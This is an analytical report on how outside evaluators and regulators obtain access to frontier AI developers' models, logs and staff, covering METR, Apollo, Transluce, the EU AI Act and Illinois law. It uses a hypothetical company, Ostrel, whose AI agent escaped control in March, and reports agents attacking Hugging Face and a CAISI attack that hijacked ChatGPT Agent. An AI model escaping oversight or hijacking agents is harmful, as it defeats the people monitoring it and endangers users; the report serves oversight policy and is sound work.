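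METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have a narrower scope, since METR checks an argument that Anthropic has already made about a risk. METR has published five of these reviews since October 2025, two of them on sections of the August 2026 report. In its review of the February report, METR assessed whether Anthropic had supplied enough information about each major claim, whether Anthropic's reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. These answers can differ because a developer may be right about a risk but argue its case badly.

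But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave its non-public evidence out of that report. METR had received some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic. An agreement should specify whether an evaluator can use what it learned in earlier work with the developer. Otherwise, the evaluator may know a relevant fact but be unable to rely on it.

### Systems and records

OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, listed checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation among the resources the company would share. Each evaluator gets only some of them, depending on "what each evaluation needs", so the agreement has to settle who decides what an evaluation needs.

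In Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, OpenAI decides what Transluce can access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in more detail than most evaluators publish. Transluce's staff can use raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and they can run some of their own tools and tests on the models. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly.

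Apollo negotiated a limit on the reasons OpenAI can give for refusing to share material. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful but hard to enforce, because a damaging training record may also contain valuable intellectual property, and an outsider who hasn't seen the record can't tell why OpenAI withheld it.

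Goodfire's pilot is unusual because its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. However, they will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who plan to use the findings to improve safety. Apollo has argued that evaluators of deception need to see activations. The published terms for Apollo include reasoning traces and checkpoints that it can query, but don't mention activations.

Press accounts disagree about METR's access to legally privileged information and model architecture at Anthropic, as they do about customer data. The fuller Reuters account puts both off limits to METR, while an earlier version, which CNA carried, lists them as grounds for redacting what METR publishes. The difference matters because evaluators may still reach the right conclusion from a document they can't quote, but may never learn that there was a problem if they can't read it.

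Legal privilege could keep important evidence from an evaluator. Companies often ask lawyers to lead the inquiry into a serious incident, and the lawyers' advice and some of their working papers may then be privileged. If Ostrel's lawyers investigated the March escape, an evaluator with access to nearly everything else might still be unable to see the most useful account of who knew what. An evaluator can guard against this by asking for the underlying evidence, such as alerts and messages, in a form that doesn't disclose legal advice.

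Agreements also cover where evaluators work. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff.

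Evaluators accept duties of confidentiality in return for access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see a model's answers. METR also gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Practices like these give developers less reason to refuse access for fear of leaks.

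### The people an evaluator can question

Evaluators want to talk to staff because documents rarely show why someone ignored an alert. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read internal documents, received written answers and interviewed key employees. Under the October 2026 agreement, METR's staff can also talk informally with Anthropic employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages them to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

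OpenAI's terms for Apollo are much more restrictive. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

This rule would tend to stop the most useful conversations. An Ostrel engineer might have seen the March alert and thought her manager dismissed it too quickly. If she isn't on the approved list, perhaps only because nobody outside her team knows about the alert, she would have to let Ostrel know she wanted to talk before she could tell the evaluators about it. She would have even less reason to come forward at OpenAI, which recently dismissed three safety researchers over information shared in outside work.

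Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But OpenAI can decline to attest to something true. Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

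In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. This would protect the Ostrel engineer only if she could also arrange an interview without telling her employer, so an agreement should allow both.

### Time

Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, from early December through the holidays, and Apollo has four months. Both periods nominally exceed the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues infer from the EU's Code of Practice.

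It also matters whether the agreement allows for work that takes longer than planned. METR and Redwood expected to spend two days on the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts. An evaluator can guard against this by agreeing in advance that the access period starts when the records are complete, or that it will be extended if they arrive late.

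Another weakness of short visits is that a company can prepare more easily for a six-week visit on a known subject than for evaluators who are always there. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a longer assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not finalised the details.

### Money and conflicts of interest

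OpenAI supplies Transluce with computing power, devices and office space but does not pay it. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free access to these developers' models, including for work other than evaluating the company that provides the access. METR can afford to turn down fees because other donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

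An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by the findings and said they had cut nothing else important to their conclusions, but an evaluator that didn't want further access might have written a harsher report.

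Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The pilot looks to thezvi much like contract work for OpenAI. That may be a useful service, and OpenAI is open about who the main audience is, but the results deserve less weight as independent assurance.

Developers fear that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. One person told Reuters that the parties had discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on whole organisations can't apply to it. A ban on individuals would be easier to justify, since it would stop one person from carrying secrets between rivals but still let an organisation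 compare several companies.

OpenAI also reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Without agreed grounds like these, a developer could withhold approval to keep out a critic.

### Publication and redaction

The agreements vary most on the right to publish, which is also what the parties have argued about hardest. At the restrictive end, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a full 61-page report on their three-week exercise there in the summer and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators told readers to expect more transparency in future.

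The November pilots are an improvement. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this category could cover most of the evidence. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the effect of redactions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

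Under METR's October agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic has also given up any veto over METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

Suppose an evaluator finds an internal message proving that Ostrel's staff saw the March alert and did nothing for nine days. Under the terms of the summer exercise, readers might learn only that Ostrel's monitoring needed work. Under Apollo's terms, they could learn about the delay and that Ostrel had removed the evidence for it. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, readers still wouldn't see the message, but the evaluator could add that it contained no customer data, legal advice or details of the model's architecture, and that Ostrel had no good reason to remove it.

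Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction could hide a whole incident. Ostrel's agent escaped in March, and Ostrel released the model in May. Under a rule like Transluce's, an evaluator who learned of the escape in April could publish nothing about it until the release, when it would be too late for the public to influence the decision to release the model. The restriction is especially harmful because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

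The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an oversight committee that Transluce describes as independent. So at least one body with some authority over the company will read the results on internal models, but the public has to trust the committee to act on them.

### How METR agreed redactions with four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.

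METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, states that the companies had no editorial control.

Under this procedure, a company has a say only over whether METR may reveal a particular fact, and can't ask METR to soften a conclusion it dislikes. METR could also support its conclusions with tests of public models, the companies' published safety reports and other public literature, so a conclusion that rests on several sources can still have support if a company refuses to release one of them.

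A company could still leave readers with a false impression by approving the flattering facts and holding back the rest, even if every published sentence was true. METR would have known and could have changed its overall judgement, but it would have struggled to explain why. A right to publicly dispute a refusal, like the one METR later obtained from Anthropic, would reduce this problem.

METR designed the exercise to cover whole companies and to repeat at intervals, independently of any model's release. This design suits a risk that arises inside the company, because a model can cause harm there months before customers see it. It also lets evaluators negotiate over redactions without the pressure of a launch date.

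### The dispute over control

Anthropic and OpenAI reached the terms they announced after hard negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

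Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

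The Reuters account relies on unnamed people, but the companies' replies leave much of it undisputed. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators, and its lowest tier still includes those rights. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text, but it could still want control over a large part of the evidence. Reuters also saw a contract whose wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly use such terms with the firms they work with, but the terms are a poor fit for an evaluator, whose purpose is to tell outsiders something that the company knows and they don't.

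Some of this conflict would remain even if everyone acted in good faith. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. For example, METR estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and the methods behind the speed-up would interest both a rival and anyone worried about losing control of AI. In such cases an evaluator can often publish the size of an effect and withhold how the company achieved it. If the two sides agreed to this compromise in advance, they would not have to argue over each sentence.

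### When the two sides disagree

In Transluce's pilot, a dispute over access or redactions goes first to a contact person at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can approach the committee directly if that doesn't resolve the dispute. This is better than leaving the decision with the manager who refused the request, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation rules on the dispute.

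METR's recourse in a dispute with Anthropic is to complain publicly. This can work well against a large, visible redaction, but it works less well against a slow reply or a missing folder, because an evaluator may hesitate to quarrel publicly with the developer over these. An agreement could send such disputes to an outside arbitrator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, who could rule within a few days. Both sides would give up some control, but the arbitrator could judge a secrecy claim by reading the disputed passage itself.

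Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work of METR's staff reasonably well. But Anthropic chose METR and negotiated what its staff may report, and a bank can't do either with its regulator.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers think that OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, so they are likely to miss doubts that people share with colleagues but leave out of formal documents.

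Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive research tools and models.

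Ahmad may well be right about the tools, since raw reasoning and training checkpoints are among the records that developers guard most closely. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and an employee can read Slack and talk to a colleague without permission. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why the access fell short of Altman's promise, because he had set the standard himself and Anthropic had announced something close to it a month earlier.

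OpenAI also said the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because those commitments are so limited. thezvi thought the omission of Altman's pledge from the announcement suggested that the company was retreating from it. The planned follow-up with Transluce will be a fair test of whether it is, because OpenAI has said the follow-up will bring broader and deeper access.

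The four pilots better meet one of the open letter's conditions because their evaluators have different specialities and will look at training, testing, monitoring and model internals. Anthropic has so far given employee-like access only to METR, and one team of six can't be expert in everything.

### What government institutes get by agreement

Some public bodies also rely on the developer's consent. OpenAI was early to sign voluntary agreements with two of them, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint attempts to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse, tests of whole products for security flaws, and quick exchanges to fix what the testers find.

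CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and used it to learn how the system's parts fit together. It then tested the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI initially thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

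The institutes have national security expertise that most private evaluators lack, and they don't depend on developers for income. They can also strengthen private evaluators, as UK AISI does by helping to fund METR. But under a voluntary agreement, an institute is in much the same position as METR or Transluce when a developer won't share a record. It can ask again or report the refusal.

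## Obtaining access under European Union law

Until the summer of 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, as the British and American institutes do. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not yet led to access.

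On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order a provider to reduce a risk, according to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of the enforcement work.

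In the Ostrel example, an EU regulator asked Ostrel Ireland about the agent that escaped in March and got a folder of customer complaints. Suppose the AI Office now starts again, seeking the agent's transcripts and the checkpoint it was running on. Ostrel Labs, which trained the model, is the provider. Ostrel Ireland is its EU representative, which the Act requires a foreign provider to appoint. The AI Office can request the transcripts under Article 91 of the Act because they are information, but it needs Article 92 for the checkpoint.

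### Documents and information

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documentation and any other information needed to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model and covers matters such as technical documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce such risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents.

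According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, identify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Ostrel did not produce the agent's transcripts for a regulator, so the AI Office would request them as additional information and link the request to a duty, in this case assessing the risk of losing control of an agent. Ostrel could easily challenge a request for every log from March as excessive, but it would find it harder to resist a request for the escaped agent's transcripts, the alerts it triggered and the records of how staff responded to them. The AI Office could also ask which company in the group holds each of these.

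A company that receives a request from the AI Office should check whether it is binding. Requests to model providers under Article 91 are. The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, the products built on a model, and for these it can send a "simple" request that the company may ignore. If the company does answer, the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply.

The Act set up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information if they show that it is necessary and proportionate, but the AI Office can refuse.

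The Act sets no standard deadline. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission sets one for each request and can extend it if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. The regulation lays down how the Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings against providers. Ostrel would have to send its files electronically, with a qualified electronic signature. If the Commission can't open a file, it treats the file as not received and gives the sender time to fix the problem.

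The same rule covers files that contain malware. This is a sensible precaution for ordinary documents, but agent transcripts can include working attack code. Ostrel could send exactly what the AI Office asked for and have it rejected, so the two should agree on a safe format first.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

The transcripts would show what the agent did in March, but the AI Office has to run the model to find out whether the agent would do the same again, or something worse. The Hugging Face investigators could not run the model.

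*Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission, official text as amended in July 2026) allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model classed as posing systemic risk, without first requesting information. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

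Under the Act, the AI Office can investigate systemic risks "in particular" after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which suggests that it can also investigate without one. The panel adopts an alert by simple majority and must include its reasons and the relevant facts.

If the AI Office relied on the compliance ground in the Ostrel case, it would have to wait for the reply and explain what was missing from it. The systemic-risk ground is faster, and the March escape seems to fit it well. But the AI Office would have to show a risk at the level of the EU, which is harder than identifying what a reply left out. It could reasonably cite both grounds.

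Before requesting access, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the model's internal tests, its safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This step is optional but useful, because outsiders seldom know what a developer calls its checkpoints or what software runs them. In the dialogue, Ostrel's engineers could tell the AI Office which checkpoint the agent used and whether it still exists.

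The provider also learns from the dialogue that the AI Office may request access, and Article 92 contains no order to preserve material in the meantime. In its first letter, the AI Office should therefore ask the provider to preserve the checkpoint.

### What an access decision can demand

If the dialogue isn't enough, the Commission can adopt a decision requesting access to the model. Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send queries to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have disputed at length what that phrase covers.

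Under Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation, access can extend to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can include "internal access" and the power to inspect and change the system's state while the evaluator is interacting with it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the wording allows it to ask for more than that.

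On paper, the Commission can order more access than any of the voluntary agreements of autumn 2026 provide. This includes changing the system's state in mid-conversation, which plausibly covers experiments on a model's activations and the experiment in which Apollo deleted a model's thoughts about being tested. It also includes the "employee-like access" that Altman promised but OpenAI's pilots did not deliver.

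The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Such constraints might include a safety filter left switched on or a slow connection, since an evaluator may need thousands of long agent runs. The Commission can prevent slow connections by setting minimum speeds and volumes in its decision.

Access under these powers must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the AI Office has to decide what it is trying to find out and then what access it needs. To see whether Ostrel's agent would escape again, it needs to run the checkpoint with the agent's tools in a copy of the test environment. It could do all this on Ostrel's machines, so it would struggle to justify taking a copy of the weights. The regulation lists access to weights but doesn't specify whether officials may keep a copy.

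etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, and that it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

### Switching off the developer's logs

Under Article 2(3), the Commission can require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model. On an ordinary API, the provider can see every query, so it could train the model on the Commission's questions or guess from them what the Commission suspects.

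However, those logs also protect the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping audit trails, which record who connected to a server and what they did there, when outsiders get deep access. Without them, a developer might never find out that an expert working for the Commission had copied something they shouldn't have.

The Commission can switch off logging only "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, which allows for a compromise. Ostrel could keep recording which accounts connected and how much data was transferred out of its systems, but not the Commission's questions or the answers. The Commission could keep the full record in case of a leak. The power covers only traces of the Commission's access, so Ostrel couldn't use it to justify losing the agent's transcripts from March.

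### Choosing the experts

The AI Office will often need help monitoring every large developer, since 40 of its staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, and Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation offers several ways to find them. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and use the replies to build a standing list, from which it can later choose experts without a new procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or buy expertise through public procurement. It has already issued a tender for technical help that includes testing the safety and security of AI agents.

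When vetting an expert under Article 3, the Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether it has worked for the Commission before. The Commission also has to look at the expert's contracts with any provider, not only the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert declares its interests and promises confidentiality, and the Commission checks its security arrangements before appointing it.

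These rules will be difficult for the organisations that know most about frontier models. The Commission must consider contracts like those that METR, Apollo and Transluce have with developers, but the regulation doesn't automatically disqualify evaluators for having them. This seems right, because an evaluator that accepted no money and kept its right to criticise is in a different position from a paid consultant, and a strict ban could leave the Commission with only experts who had never worked inside a frontier laboratory.

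A provider can object to an expert in a reasoned submission, but it has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to maintain adequate security, or if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. (The clause on objections cites Article 3(4), but the right to object is in Article 3(5), evidently a drafting error.) The standard for objections is high, which prevents a developer from stalling an evaluation by repeatedly questioning the experts' credentials. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each person that Transluce sends.

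### The two documents for Ostrel

The AI Office would draft two documents. The table lists what each must contain, with invented details. Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation requires only the access decision to include the entries on means and conditions.

| Required content | Information request for the logs | Access decision for the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 91 | Article 92, on the compliance ground, the systemic-risk ground or both |
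| Purpose (and, for access, reasons) | To check whether Ostrel Labs assessed and reduced the risk of an agent escaping | To find out whether the model would escape again, which the logs can't show |
| What Ostrel Labs has to provide | The escaped agent's transcripts, the alerts it set off and the records of the staff's response | The March checkpoint, the agent's tools, its raw reasoning and a copy of the test environment |
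| Technical means and conditions | None required | Remote use of Ostrel's machines, safety filters off, no logging of the Commission's queries |
| Time limit | 15 working days | 10 working days to open access, which then lasts for 30 |
| Warning of fines | For incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | For failure to provide access |

Ostrel's lawyers would probably focus most on the checkpoint. The Commission can demand the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and Ostrel could argue that this means the model it released in May, not an unfinished version from March. The AI Office has the stronger argument if both come from the same training run. Its case would be weaker if the agent had been running on a separate research model that Ostrel never sold.

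The AI Office has reason to request logs in a separate document from the access decision. It can demand employee-level access, and employees can read the logs, but Article 2 concerns access to a model, and a transcript of an agent's past actions isn't obviously part of one. Separate documents require little extra work, and a successful challenge to one would leave the other in place.

### What the powers lack

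Article 92 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, does not give the AI Office the right to enter the premises of a developer such as Ostrel Labs, open cabinets or copy a server. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers over models as requesting information, evaluating a model and requiring measures such as withdrawing it from the market. Any legal basis for a visit would have to come from the Act's separate regime for AI systems, in Article 75.

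The Commission can get access to hosting infrastructure only if the provider grants it, and it can't send someone in to take the checkpoint. If Ostrel Labs refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 also limits whom the Commission can address an access decision to. The provider or its representative must comply, acting through the people authorised to represent it. The AI Office can't use this article to get the network records from Ostrel Cloud or the first draft from Fennick Testing. It can order Ostrel Labs to provide access to machines that Ostrel Cloud runs, and Ostrel Labs would then have to arrange that access.

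Foreign law can also delay or prevent access. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes how the EU waited months to test Mythos following US export-control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. However carefully the Commission drafts its decision, a developer can't give it access to a model that the US government forbids the developer to share.

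The most serious dispute is over whether the Act covers models still in development. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that the rules don't apply in those phases. The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

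Article 55 partly supports the Commission because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. After releasing its model in May, Ostrel could hardly claim that an escape in March was irrelevant to whether it had assessed the model's risks. The exemption is a much better defence for a model that never goes on sale. This gap is important because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model.

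### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice gives outsiders another, weaker route to access. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta had not signed by May 2026. Signatories are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information about them, and time to complete their work.

The Code is voluntary and gives external evaluators no enforceable rights. Suppose Ostrel Labs has signed the Code but gives its external evaluator, Fennick Testing, five days with a heavily filtered model. Fennick can tell both Ostrel and the AI Office that this falls short of the Code, but it can't demand more time or a different version of the model. The AI Office decides what to do next.

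Ostrel would still have to meet its legal duties. Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to let outside evaluators in. Signing the Code is one way for a provider to show compliance. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. A signatory that treats external evaluators poorly could lose some of that trust, so the Code gives Ostrel a reason to be generous even though Fennick can't force it to be.

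If the Commission appointed Fennick as its own expert, Fennick would work under an access decision enforceable by fines. However, the Commission would have to weigh Fennick's existing contract with Ostrel Labs as a reason against appointing it.

### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. On 26 August 2026 Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. (Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which can't be right if the press had the story three days earlier.)

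Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

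*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation, because assessing advanced models takes high-level expertise and enough time. The Code's vague term "appropriate" now has some practical effect, because a company has to explain its treatment of evaluators to the authority that can fine it.

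OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This was an early sign of why the office's binding power matters, since a company that volunteers documents can choose which ones to send and leave difficult questions unanswered.

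By November the Commission had sent the two companies more questions. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 October the scientific panel had held a special meeting on that subject and on loss of control.

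Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported it. The groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check claims about computing power and test results. An information request does little to solve that problem, because the information in the provider's reply is also self-declared.

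In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Those proceedings can end in a fine, but the Commission can evaluate a model without opening them. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it had apparently not yet used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models over the incidents.

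## Obtaining access under United States law

No federal law gives an American regulator powers comparable to those the EU's AI Office has over AI models. So far, Illinois is the only state to require developers to hire a private auditor and open their records to it. Federal and state officials can also use general investigative powers to compel a company to produce records, usually when they suspect that it has misled or harmed the public.

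### The audit duty in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets this definition, whichever is later.

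The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

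The developer writes the framework, which limits what the audit can show. Suppose the framework of the invented company Ostrel Labs promised only that staff would review monitoring alerts within a month. If they took three weeks to review the alert about the agent that escaped in March, an auditor could find that Ostrel had complied. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, and could still criticise the delay there.

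The audit could matter a great deal in a case like Ostrel's, because the company might never have had to report the escape. Illinois requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that copied some files to an outside website probably meets neither test. But the framework has to cover risks from internal use, so an auditor checking that part could ask for the alerts and become the first outsider to learn of the escape.

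The duties to have a framework and to undergo an audit start on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois law to examine. The Act requires the developer to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could take a long time to appear.

### What the Illinois auditor can see

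SB 315 requires an audit and gives the auditor a right of access, but it doesn't define the extent of that access. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The audit provisions don't mention logs, weights, queries to a model, interviews with staff or the length of the auditor's stay. They also don't establish who decides what is reasonably necessary when the auditor and the developer disagree.

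The word "materials" fairly clearly covers logs and internal test results, but less clearly covers time on the developer's machines to run a checkpoint with its safeguards off. An auditor could argue that it can't judge Ostrel's risk assessments without repeating some of the tests. Ostrel could reply that the audit concerns compliance and that the test reports are enough.

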